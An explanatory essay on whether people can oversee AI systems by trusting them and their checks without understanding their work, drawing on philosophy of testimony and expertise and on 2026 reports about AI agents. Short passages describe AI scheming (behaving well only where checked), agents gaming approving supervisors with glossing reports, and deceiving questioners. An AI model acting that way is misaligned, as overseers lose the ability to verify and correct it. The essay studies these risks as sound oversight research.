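# Can humans oversee AI systems through trust instead of understanding?

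## What is the difference between trusting an AI system and understanding it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system's work with the power to accept, reject, correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the demand for oversight to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Someone who oversees ordinary software can usually work out, given time, what it did and why. But AI systems now write software, run experiments and prove theorems in such volume, and sometimes at such difficulty, that the people responsible for them often cannot work out what the systems did and why. So it matters whether someone who does not understand a system's work can still oversee it by trusting the system or the checks around it.

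Understanding something means grasping why it is so, well enough to explain it and predict what would change it. Trust means accepting dependence on a person, system or process that could let one down, without fully checking its work. Understanding can be a reason for trust, and people often trust a colleague because they understand a good deal about how the colleague works. But even specialists take other people's word for most of what surrounds their specialty. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief because of evidence that only someone else has or can assess.

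### How developers make AI systems

A conventional program is a list of instructions that one programmer writes and another can read. The systems behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with nearly random weights and feed the network text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to make the network better at predicting the next word. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developers run further rounds of training, in which the algorithm strengthens whatever led to answers that human raters or automatic tests marked as good. The developers choose the data and write the algorithm, but the algorithm sets the weights, and nothing in the process labels what any weight is for.

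Developers can print out every weight in a neural network, but they have no way to interpret the printout. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the genomics researcher Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, explain that a network's abilities are spread across vast stretches of the network rather than contained in neat modules. The weights interact to combine patterns and exceptions according to context. This spread-out structure also makes the networks powerful. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to map what a network computes, and Chater and Myers credit this work with real insights but doubt that it will be practical on its own. Philosophers call the difficulty epistemic opacity, which means that a person cannot follow or survey the relevant steps of a process.

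### What an overseer might understand

People may still be able to oversee a system that is opaque in this way, because there is more than one thing to understand. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head for fresh bleeding, marks the suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or an emergency doctor makes the diagnosis with the tool's help. Above them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. The senior radiologist needs to know about brains and the safety officer about error rates, but neither needs to know anything about the tool's weights.

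An overseer of an AI tool that reads medical scans might understand the tool's claim ("there is a bleed here") or the argument for it, which is the features of the image that point to a bleed and not to something harmless. The overseer might also understand the computations that turned the image into a probability, or the process that trained and tested the tool, including which hospitals supplied the scans, who labelled them, and how the tool did in trials. It is easy to understand one of these without understanding another. A schoolchild can understand what Fermat's Last Theorem claims but will almost certainly never follow the proof, and a hospital can know a great deal about a tool's trials and nothing about its computations.

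Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must understand an AI system well enough to recognise when to intervene, and must have the control to do so. They call it an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without providing the means to prevent it.

### What an overseer might trust

"Trust in AI" is just as vague. It can mean trust in the AI itself, in a checking procedure such as a set of automatic tests, or in the people and institutions that run the AI or the checks. Someone can trust the checking procedure while thinking poorly of the AI.

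A case from November 2026 shows how different the last of these can be from the others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it on a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the central finding that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks was running at 1.9 times its historical rate, and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. An outsider who accepts that explanation without having examined most of the grounds for it is trusting both METR and the arrangement that let METR disclose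 how much was missing.

A patient about to have an operation illustrates the difference between reliance, trust and trustworthiness. The patient relies on the anaesthetic pump, which means acting on the expectation that it will work, without any assumption about motives. The patient trusts the surgeon, who could be careless or could recommend surgery for the fee. Trustworthiness is what would make that trust well placed, here the surgeon's skill and honesty, and it doesn't depend on how the patient feels. Because the patient can't judge surgical skill, a licensing board does some of the judging, and the patient's trust shifts partly from the surgeon to the board.

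Calibrated trust is more demanding, because it has to match actual reliability in each case. A patient with calibrated trust would trust the surgeon more for a knee replacement, which the surgeon performs every week, than for an operation the surgeon has done twice. A licence doesn't help much with this, because the board makes a single judgement about the surgeon as a whole. The patient would need the surgeon's results broken down by operation, or the advice of someone who has seen them.

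AI systems' abilities vary across tasks at least as much as surgeons' do. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents (AI systems that use a computer's tools to carry out many-step tasks) succeed without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate for August to mid-October 2026 was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An overseer who trusted the agents equally on both jobs would be badly wrong about at least one.

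The same grid fits an engineer who must decide whether to approve code that an AI agent has written:

| | Patient facing an operation | Engineer approving AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the claim | "This artery needs a bypass" | "This change fixes the login fault and breaks nothing else" |
| Understanding the argument | The scan, and the trials that compare surgery with drugs | The code line by line, and the agent's reasons for writing it that way |
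| Understanding the inner workings | The surgeon's brain | The weights of the model behind the agent |
| Understanding the training and testing | Medical school, supervised operations, examinations | The training data and methods, and the developer's tests of the model |
| Trusting the expert or the AI | The surgeon | The coding agent |
| Trusting a checking procedure | A second opinion, or an audit of surgical results | Automatic tests, or review by a different AI |
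| Trusting people and institutions | The licensing board and the hospital | The colleagues who maintain the tests, and the company that trained the model |

Working engineers vary in how far they understand AI-generated code and how far they rely on trust. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the product. Their understanding was often partial, since 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail. Another 11% were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests, which is trust in a procedure. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. And 47% said their organisations used AI agents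 to review code that the same agents had written, in which case trusting the review amounts to trusting the AI. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and the answers are self-reported, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Why the question is pressing

AI agents are doing more work, and longer tasks, than they were at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, examines how the company's own researchers use agents. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The rise does not measure ability alone, because researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, as OpenAI cautioned. This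 hardly matters for oversight, since either way more finished work reaches people who did not take part in making it.

AI agents also produce a lot of work to understand. According to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Understanding it would take more than reading it, and these employees had the less technical material. They have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, so part of what they oversee now reaches them through another piece of software.

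In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. But the company warned that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor", and that nobody can assume safety work will keep pace.

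### Two theses about oversight

One response is that oversight without understanding is a rubber stamp. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that if the rules ask a human only to approve or reject an output, a human who understands nothing about it can satisfy them. He imagines an agent reporting that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This may be a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions, but the sentence would read the same either way and gives the human nothing to test. A useful report would add a reason that someone could check and find false if it were invented, for instance that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists.

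Lumbroso thinks the problem gets worse when agents supervise other agents. An agent that needs only approval will aim for what its supervisor tends to accept, which is a proxy for doing the task well. Over several layers of such supervision, errors accumulate unnoticed, while the person at the top sees a series of approvals. That person may not be checking carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they receive and stop paying close attention over time.

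Lumbroso's position is less extreme than the phrase "rubber stamp" suggests. He describes having AI systems build an entire mobile application for him without ever reading the language it was written in. He tested whether the app served its purpose, looked at screenshots, and asked for a reason with every design choice. He could verify the reasons that concerned the app's purpose. He could read and challenge the technical reasons, but someone else would have had to verify them. He offers the episode as an illustration, and it comes from one skilled practitioner with no comparison case. Still, it shows that he is asking for comprehension of the purpose and a record of reasons that some competent person could check.

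The opposing view is that complex societies have always kept control of experts without relying on understanding their work. Health ministers, judges and patients cannot follow most of what surgeons do, but they keep surgeons in check with licences, second opinions, audits and lawsuits. On this view, it is wrong to require that people understand AI systems in order to oversee them, because the same requirement would have ruled out modern medicine.

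Chater and Myers argue that individuals also trust one another without inspecting the roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections in a human brain. Instead, people ask each other for reasons, pose hypothetical cases, and notice when an answer contradicts an earlier one. An AI's explanation of itself may have no reliable connection to the computation that produced its answer, but Chater and Myers reply that human explanations are often no better, since psychologists have found that people regularly make up plausible reasons after the fact. They think conversation works because people test one another's reasons, and they propose testing an AI's reasons in the same way throughout its use.

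Chater and Myers acknowledge that the comparison with neighbours has limits. Humans have some basis for guessing at one another's goals because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history, but they have much less basis for guessing at an AI's. An AI might also pass every conversational test while deceiving its questioners. The comparison also hides the fact that cross-examination works best when the questioner can tell a good answer from a bad one, which takes some grasp of the claim and the argument. Chater and Myers therefore have a good case that overseers can do without understanding an AI's inner workings, but a weaker case that they can do without understanding its claims and arguments.

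Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once each side specifies what people need to understand. Lumbroso does not require anyone to read the weights, and defenders of institutions do not usually claim that surgeons could be kept honest if no surgeon understood surgery. The two sides still disagree about cases where no human can follow the AI's argument at all, and the overseer can rely only on the checks and the people who run them.

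Researchers call it scheming when an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal that its overseers did not intend. A scheming system would have a reason to behave well wherever it expected to be checked, so its good record would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The research field that tries to keep humans in charge under these conditions is called scalable oversight, and it covers methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. If these methods fall short, people can restrict what the AI does or accept a handoff, in which they give the AI the important decisions or the power to do great harm.

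## When is it reasonable to believe an expert whose reasons one cannot follow?

Hardly anyone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer has read the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed this among the things he believed without having the evidence, along with the reason his car kept stalling and the nature of his irregular heartbeat. He could have looked into any one of them, but not all. Hardwig argued that such beliefs can be perfectly rational, although philosophers had long taken thinking for oneself to be the core of rationality. He also argued that a layperson who refuses to defer to experts (to adopt their judgement in place of their own) is usually being irrational.

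### Hardwig's argument

Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. Suppose also that the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the claim, for instance because the layperson knows that the expert has spent years on the relevant research. According to Hardwig, the layperson then has a good reason to believe the claim too.

On Hardwig's account, B's reason for believing the claim is evidence about A, the expert, and not evidence for the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer gets no stronger when one more person hears that oncologists have studied the matter. And if everybody in a chain of people relied on the next, and nobody at the end had done the research, the whole chain would be worthless. Other philosophers would count an expert's word as evidence for the claim itself, and Hardwig admits that this depends on how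 one defines evidence. His argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

A person may be unable to do an expert's research, judge whether it was done well, or even understand what the expert found. Hardwig was in this position with relativity, because he had struggled hopelessly with first-year calculus and could not read the books that supported his belief. He still thought the belief was rational, because the members of a complex society together know far more that bears on any given belief than one of them could ever learn. If only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, people would become less rational as their society discovered more.

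Hardwig then concluded that if B has good reason to think there is expert opinion on a question, B should not make up his or her own mind about it. He expected many philosophers to resist this conclusion. B can put objections to A, but only someone with A's training can tell whether an objection is any good, so B may have to accept that it fails while still finding it convincing. B can also ask other experts about A, as a patient asks a family doctor about the local cardiologists, but B then has to rely on their judgment too.

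He allowed some exceptions. B may refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test A's arguments directly and will detect a colleague's bias. If the best experts disagree, B should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, admit that any belief B forms has no rational basis.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that the experiments cost perhaps $10 million and that the team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and the accelerator. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions went through more than two million pictures and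 measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. The group that analysed about a third of the data needed 60 person-years. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might call for.

Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows the result. One is that a physicist on the team can know it vicariously, without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the result. The other is that only the team knows it, so its members may say "we know" but not "I know". This second answer preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but it means the knower is not a person. Hardwig let his readers choose between the two. He saw little appeal in the remaining option, denying that cooperative science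 produces knowledge at all. Someone deciding whether to rely on the paper does not have to settle the question, because on either answer the physicists are rational to rely on one another.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that knowledge rests on trust between researchers as well as on evidence. A physicist who cannot repeat a colleague's measurements depends on the colleague's honesty and care as well as on the data. Hardwig called such trust "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this conceded too much to the sceptic, because "blind" suggests that a layperson can have no rational grounds for trusting an expert. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, describes two kinds of grounds people might have, which are evidence of a particular scientist's competence and moral character, and evidence about the practices and institutions of the scientist's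 community. Hardwig himself required a person who trusts an expert to have good reasons for believing that the expert has good reasons, but he wrote much less about where that person would get them.

### Whether a speaker has to earn belief

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of learning something from what someone else says, whether in court or in conversation with a friend. As Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony*, David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more necessary to human life than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker.

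Hume and, more recently, Elizabeth Fricker held that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces learning from others to perception, memory and inference. Its defenders worry about gullibility. If hearers needed no positive reasons, they say, a reader would be justified in believing an anonymous blogger on any subject as long as nothing counted against the blogger.

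Reductionists have had trouble saying what the positive reasons could be. One candidate is the observation that people mostly tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has personally checked enough history, medicine or biology to establish this, and that checking one person's word against another's is circular. Fricker added that an overall rate of reliability would be of little use, because people are far more reliable on some topics (the music they like) than on others (politics). She and others therefore ask for reasons to believe this speaker on this occasion. Critics reply that a three-year-old learns from its parents without such reasons, and that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel has hardly any.

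Thomas Reid, Coady and Tyler Burge took the opposite view, that hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Reid compared testimony to perception. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought nature had also disposed humans to tell the truth and to believe one another. In Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, someone finds a notebook dropped by visiting aliens. It contains a report, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but would be foolish to believe it without knowing whether aliens keep diaries, write fiction or use the words as humans do.

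Lackey's position lies between the two. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough to make belief not irrational, and the speaker's statements must in fact be reliable, even if the speaker's beliefs are not. On this view, the traveller can reasonably believe the stranger, but the finder can't reasonably believe the notebook. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook, and she argues that the pupils come to know something their teacher does not.

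People listening to an expert are seldom as ignorant as the traveller, since they usually know the expert's profession, employer and training. Goldman argues that such facts matter whether or not listeners have a default right to believe. He imagines a man who sits in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. *In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) defends default trust among academics as long as fraud does not become pervasive, so this trust also depends on a fact about speakers that someone would have to find out. A default right to believe does not help when two experts contradict each other, because the listener cannot believe both.

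### How a novice can choose between two experts

Goldman considers a novice who must choose between two experts before having any chance to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings from other experts, signs of bias, and past track records.

An expert's arguments give a novice limited help, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice is also badly placed to judge how well the premises support the conclusion. But the novice can watch how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice infers the conclusion from the expert's performance instead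 of from the premises. This evidence is fragile, because well-coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly. The legal scholar Scott Brewer warned that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay highly for it, as in adversarial courts.

Credentials are a kind of agreement, because the people who award them check that candidates have mastered the field's methods and accept its basic propositions. A diploma in astrology certifies real mastery of astrology, so a credential is a reason to believe an expert only if there is independent reason to think that the field's claims are reliable.

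Bias is often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored analyses reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Distortion may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, a novice who knows about the gap has good reason to look for a nonprofit-sponsored study before believing a company's. Bias shared by a whole field is much harder to catch. If everyone in a discipline exaggerates its results to win funding, comparing its members won't reveal the exaggeration.

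Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of the five. Novices can sometimes use them because a claim that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up. A car owner who has no idea which repair will work can see whether the car starts afterwards. Success is unlikely to be luck when the expert had to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands, or one series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

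Jurors cannot collect the track records of the witnesses in front of them, and on many disputed questions nobody has a track record to check. But a few proven experts can vouch for others by training or recommending them, which is why a medical degree has value and an astrology diploma does not.

### When a second expert's agreement adds evidence

Agreement among experts can mislead, even though it looks like the easiest of the five kinds of evidence to use, since counting the experts who agree takes no expertise. Goldman gives the example of a guru with a thousand disciples who believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word.

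He proves the point with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let H be a hypothesis, and let X stand for the fact that a first expert believes H. A novice who learns X should multiply the odds on H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of X if H is true divided by the probability of X if H is false:

P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not-H)

Now the novice learns Y, the fact that a second expert believes H as well. The likelihood ratio for X and Y together splits into two factors:

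[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not-H)]

The left-hand factor is the ratio that the novice has already used. The second expert's agreement therefore adds evidence only if the right-hand factor is greater than 1, which means that the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A disciple agrees with the guru in both cases, so the factor is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds don't change. They also don't change if a less devoted follower agrees 40% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong.

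Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the first expert believes 80% of true hypotheses of a certain kind and 20% of false ones, so the left-hand factor is 4. Suppose also that the novice initially gives H a 50% probability.

| The second expert | Agrees when H is true | Agrees when H is false | Right-hand factor | Novice's final confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | – | – | – | 80% |
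| Repeats whatever the first believes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Follows the first 40% of the time, right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Reviews the first's reasons and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Works separately and is equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Experts therefore don't need to be completely independent of each other. A second expert can add evidence by running a separate experiment, or by checking the first expert's reasoning and finding no flaws.

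A minority can also outweigh a majority. Suppose two independent experts of this quality accept H, while an equally good guru and a hundred disciples reject it. The two independent experts multiply the odds on H by 16, and the guru's whole camp divides them by 4, so the novice should be 80% confident in H, although 101 of the 103 people reject it. Similarly, even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not advise a novice to side with them, because he assumes they depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

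It is usually hard for a novice to tell whether experts reached their views independently. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no information about this may assume they did, and so may treat the number of experts who agree as evidence. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person. He did think a novice might have reason to expect scientists to criticize one another, which would make them at least partly independent. On his view, the weight a novice can give a consensus depends on their grounds for thinking its members could have disagreed.

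### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that once a layperson has settled on an expert, the expert's belief should replace the layperson's own reasons. She took this idea, called preemption, from the political and legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing her hurry or her fear of a fine. Likewise, a patient who treats a doctor as an authority remembers her own reasons for and against the diagnosis but stops using them. If the doctor had believed the opposite, she would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

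The patient is justified in believing the doctor because she has conscientiously judged that she will do better this way than by working the matter out herself. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, defines conscientiousness as using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth.

Raz's argument for preemption is about error rates. In an invented example, an expert gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will disagree on 34 questions, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. A layperson who always defers scores 90. One who gives the expert's view extra weight but keeps his or her own answer in a random half of the disagreements scores 80 on average. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time,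 while people bet on green about 75% of the time, which would make them right 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace all of a person's other evidence. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, an accepted authority on morals, declares that women are morally inferior to men. Under preemption, it becomes rational for the churchgoer to believe this. Zagzebski had considered a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replied that the doctor stops being an authority for patients, because they trust the doctor less than their own belief that the dose is too high. But Lackey points out that patients can notice that the advice is absurd only by weighing it against what they already know, which preemption rules out. She also doubts that followers will always notice.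 People who grow up in a cult judge its leaders by standards the cult has taught them, so they can conscientiously conclude that they should believe whatever the leaders tell them.

Lackey responds to the error rates by arguing that some policies beat constant deference, such as following the expert except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. In the example above, a layperson who overrules the expert five times and is right four times scores 93. But this policy works only for someone with other relevant information, and Raz had assumed that the layperson has none. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether laypeople's confidence is a good guide to experts' mistakes. It is an excellent guide in the case of 4,000 pills an hour, but a very poor one for an amateur who feels certain of having refuted relativity, and Hardwig's advice to such a person seems right.

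Weighing an expert's opinion can come very close to simple deference. In one of Lackey's examples, a person knows that they are bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is good at it. This person would do best to take the colleague's word and give their own impressions almost no weight. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argued against any general policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own or always replacing one's own with the authority's, which is known as preemption. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, raises a different problem for preemption, which is that people who set aside their own good reasons for a belief lose the justification those reasons would have provided. She proposes that people keep using their own reasons alongside the expert's word.

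Lackey recommends treating experts as advisors rather than authorities. An advisor explains, answers questions and helps the listener to understand. She thinks this also makes it easier to choose between experts who disagree, since a layperson can tell who explains the issues clearly and listens well even without knowing who is right. This part of her case is less convincing, because a charming quack can do both, and Goldman's warning about polished debaters applies here too. Clear explanations are better evidence when they contain something the listener can check.

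Hardwig would object that some listeners cannot weigh an expert's testimony. A person who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may have no idea how to evaluate the answer. Lackey replies that this person can still have plenty of evidence about the scientist's reliability, perhaps strong enough to make belief almost automatic. That is very close to Hardwig's view, in which the listener's evidence is all about the expert. The two differ mainly over whether the listener should stay ready to change their mind.

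### What the novice must still understand

A novice still has a good deal to find out before trusting an expert, though little of it concerns the expert's subject. Hardwig's argument for deference applies only to questions where long, systematic inquiry makes people less likely to be wrong. A novice therefore needs some reason to think the field gets results, and the best reason available is success that outsiders can see. The novice also needs to know where the expertise stops, because a doctor's good record in cardiology is weak evidence for their views on diet and no evidence for their views on tax.

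Someone in the chain of testimony must also have the evidence and be able to answer questions about it. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda has not seen the scans. Her competent colleague Nancy reviewed them but had time to tell her only the diagnosis. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may know it. But Lackey argues that Matilda should not state it as an expert without qualification, because she cannot answer questions about it. Derek can reasonably trust Matilda that he has cancer, but if he wants to know how certain the diagnosis is, or whether the scans could show something else, he needs to know that Nancy reviewed them.

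Derek must also understand the claim itself. Hardwig asked whether he could know that a quark is a fundamental particle just because an eminent physicist had told him so, when he had no idea what a quark was. He did not answer directly. Whether or not such a belief counts as knowledge, the person who holds it can do very little with it, because he could not recognise evidence against it or tell whether a prediction that followed from it had come true. Derek doesn't need to be able to read a scan, but he needs to know what the diagnosis means for him, what should happen next if it is right, and what would suggest that it is wrong. Otherwise he could not use the doctors' track record even if he had it, and he could not notice when their advice had become the equivalent of 4,000 pills an hour.

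## Do the reasons for trusting human experts carry over to AI?

Derek could reasonably trust Matilda about his cancer because her colleague Nancy had reviewed the scans and could answer questions about them. Suppose an AI tool had read the scans instead, and nobody, not even the engineers who built it, could explain how it reached its diagnosis. Hardwig thought a chain of people who rely on one another is worthless unless somebody at the end has the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a chain that ends in an AI tool is any better than one in which nobody has the evidence.

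### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that science could tolerate opacity in the past because some accountable person understood each part. She agrees with Hardwig that scientists have to trust their colleagues. She means trust in a demanding sense that applies only to those who could betray us, so we can't trust a thing, which can only disappoint us. On this view, people who cross a bridge are trusting its engineers, and a biologist who uses a microscope without knowing optics is trusting its designers. Although the microscope is opaque to the biologist, its designers understand it, and the biologist could learn what they know.

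The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 2009 that some computations are so fast and complex that no human could know every step that matters. He called a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all those steps. Boge and Paul Grünke added the term "fundamentally opaque" for a process that nobody can know in full. Koskinen thinks many AI systems are opaque even to their developers. If so, no accountable person fully grasps how such a system works, and the scientists who use it have nobody to trust in the demanding sense.

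She gives the example of a patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. It is a small, round jumble of bright colours, and when it appears in a picture, the classifiers label the picture a toaster, whatever else is in the scene. Why the patch works is not entirely clear. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might not notice a subtler mistake. Scientists also make value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. They can ask a colleague to defend such a judgement, but if it emerged inside a network during training, there is no person who made it and could defend it.

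Human minds are opaque too, as Chater and Myers pointed out. Koskinen answers that science does not accept a researcher's opaque thought process as a justification. The researcher has to give an argument that others can examine, however the idea first came up. She therefore does not object when scientists use AI to suggest hypotheses and then confirm them by other means, but she worries about cases where the AI's output is itself the evidence.

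### The AlphaFold2 reply

*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) offers a counterexample in AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Since 1994, structural biologists have held a contest every two years to test such predictions. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and assessors compare each prediction with laboratory measurements without knowing who made the prediction. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's predictions were often practically indistinguishable from the measured structures.

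Ortmann argues that scientists who rely on AlphaFold2 need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and need trustworthy researchers to have done the evaluation properly. In Ortmann's view, they don't need to trust AlphaFold2 itself or find someone who understands everything it has learned. Scientists still have to trust other people, but what those people have to understand is different. The assessors in the contest had to know how to compare two protein shapes, but not how the network arrived at one of them.

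AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable case, because laboratories can measure the right answer and the contest organisers kept it secret until the entries had been submitted. But scientists use many of its predictions without testing them individually. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) points out that anyone who counts these predictions as scientific knowledge must accept either that predictions can be knowledge without following from established scientific principles, or that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the second.

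Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes a different assumption, that people can take full responsibility only for what they fully understand. Parents are usually liable for the damage a three-year-old does, although a child's brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers answer for their own conclusions without knowing everything that went on in their heads. Peters proposes a weaker standard, under which developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also warns that Koskinen's standard might excuse companies from responsibility for their products.

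The example of parents shows that someone can be liable for something they do not understand, but a parent's liability is no reason to believe what the child says. Peters also needs a reason to believe what an AI system says, and for that he cites the ways developers can check a system's outputs, such as validation, robustness tests and independent audits. He concedes that these may not yet be as comprehensive as the safeguards science has for human researchers. His reply therefore depends on the quality of the testing, as Ortmann's does.

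### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) had already offered a theory, called computational reliabilism, of how testing could justify belief in opaque results. On this theory, a researcher can be justified in believing a computer simulation's result without surveying the steps, as long as the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. The idea comes from Goldman's general theory of justification, which he illustrated with an espresso machine. One good cup makes it more likely that the next will be good if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck.

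Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models give the same result. One team compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other divided the population into cells on a map. They gave both the same starting conditions, so agreement between them would suggest that a result did not come from a quirk of either design.
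- **A history of successes and failures** with similar simulations.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

But a check can be unreliable too. A simulation with a faulty random number generator will mislead its users, however carefully they have examined everything else. Traditional reliabilists are not troubled by this, because they hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable, whether or not anyone knows that it is. Durán and Formanek think a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must also be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. This requirement leads to what they call a "retrospective reliability chain", and they admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends.

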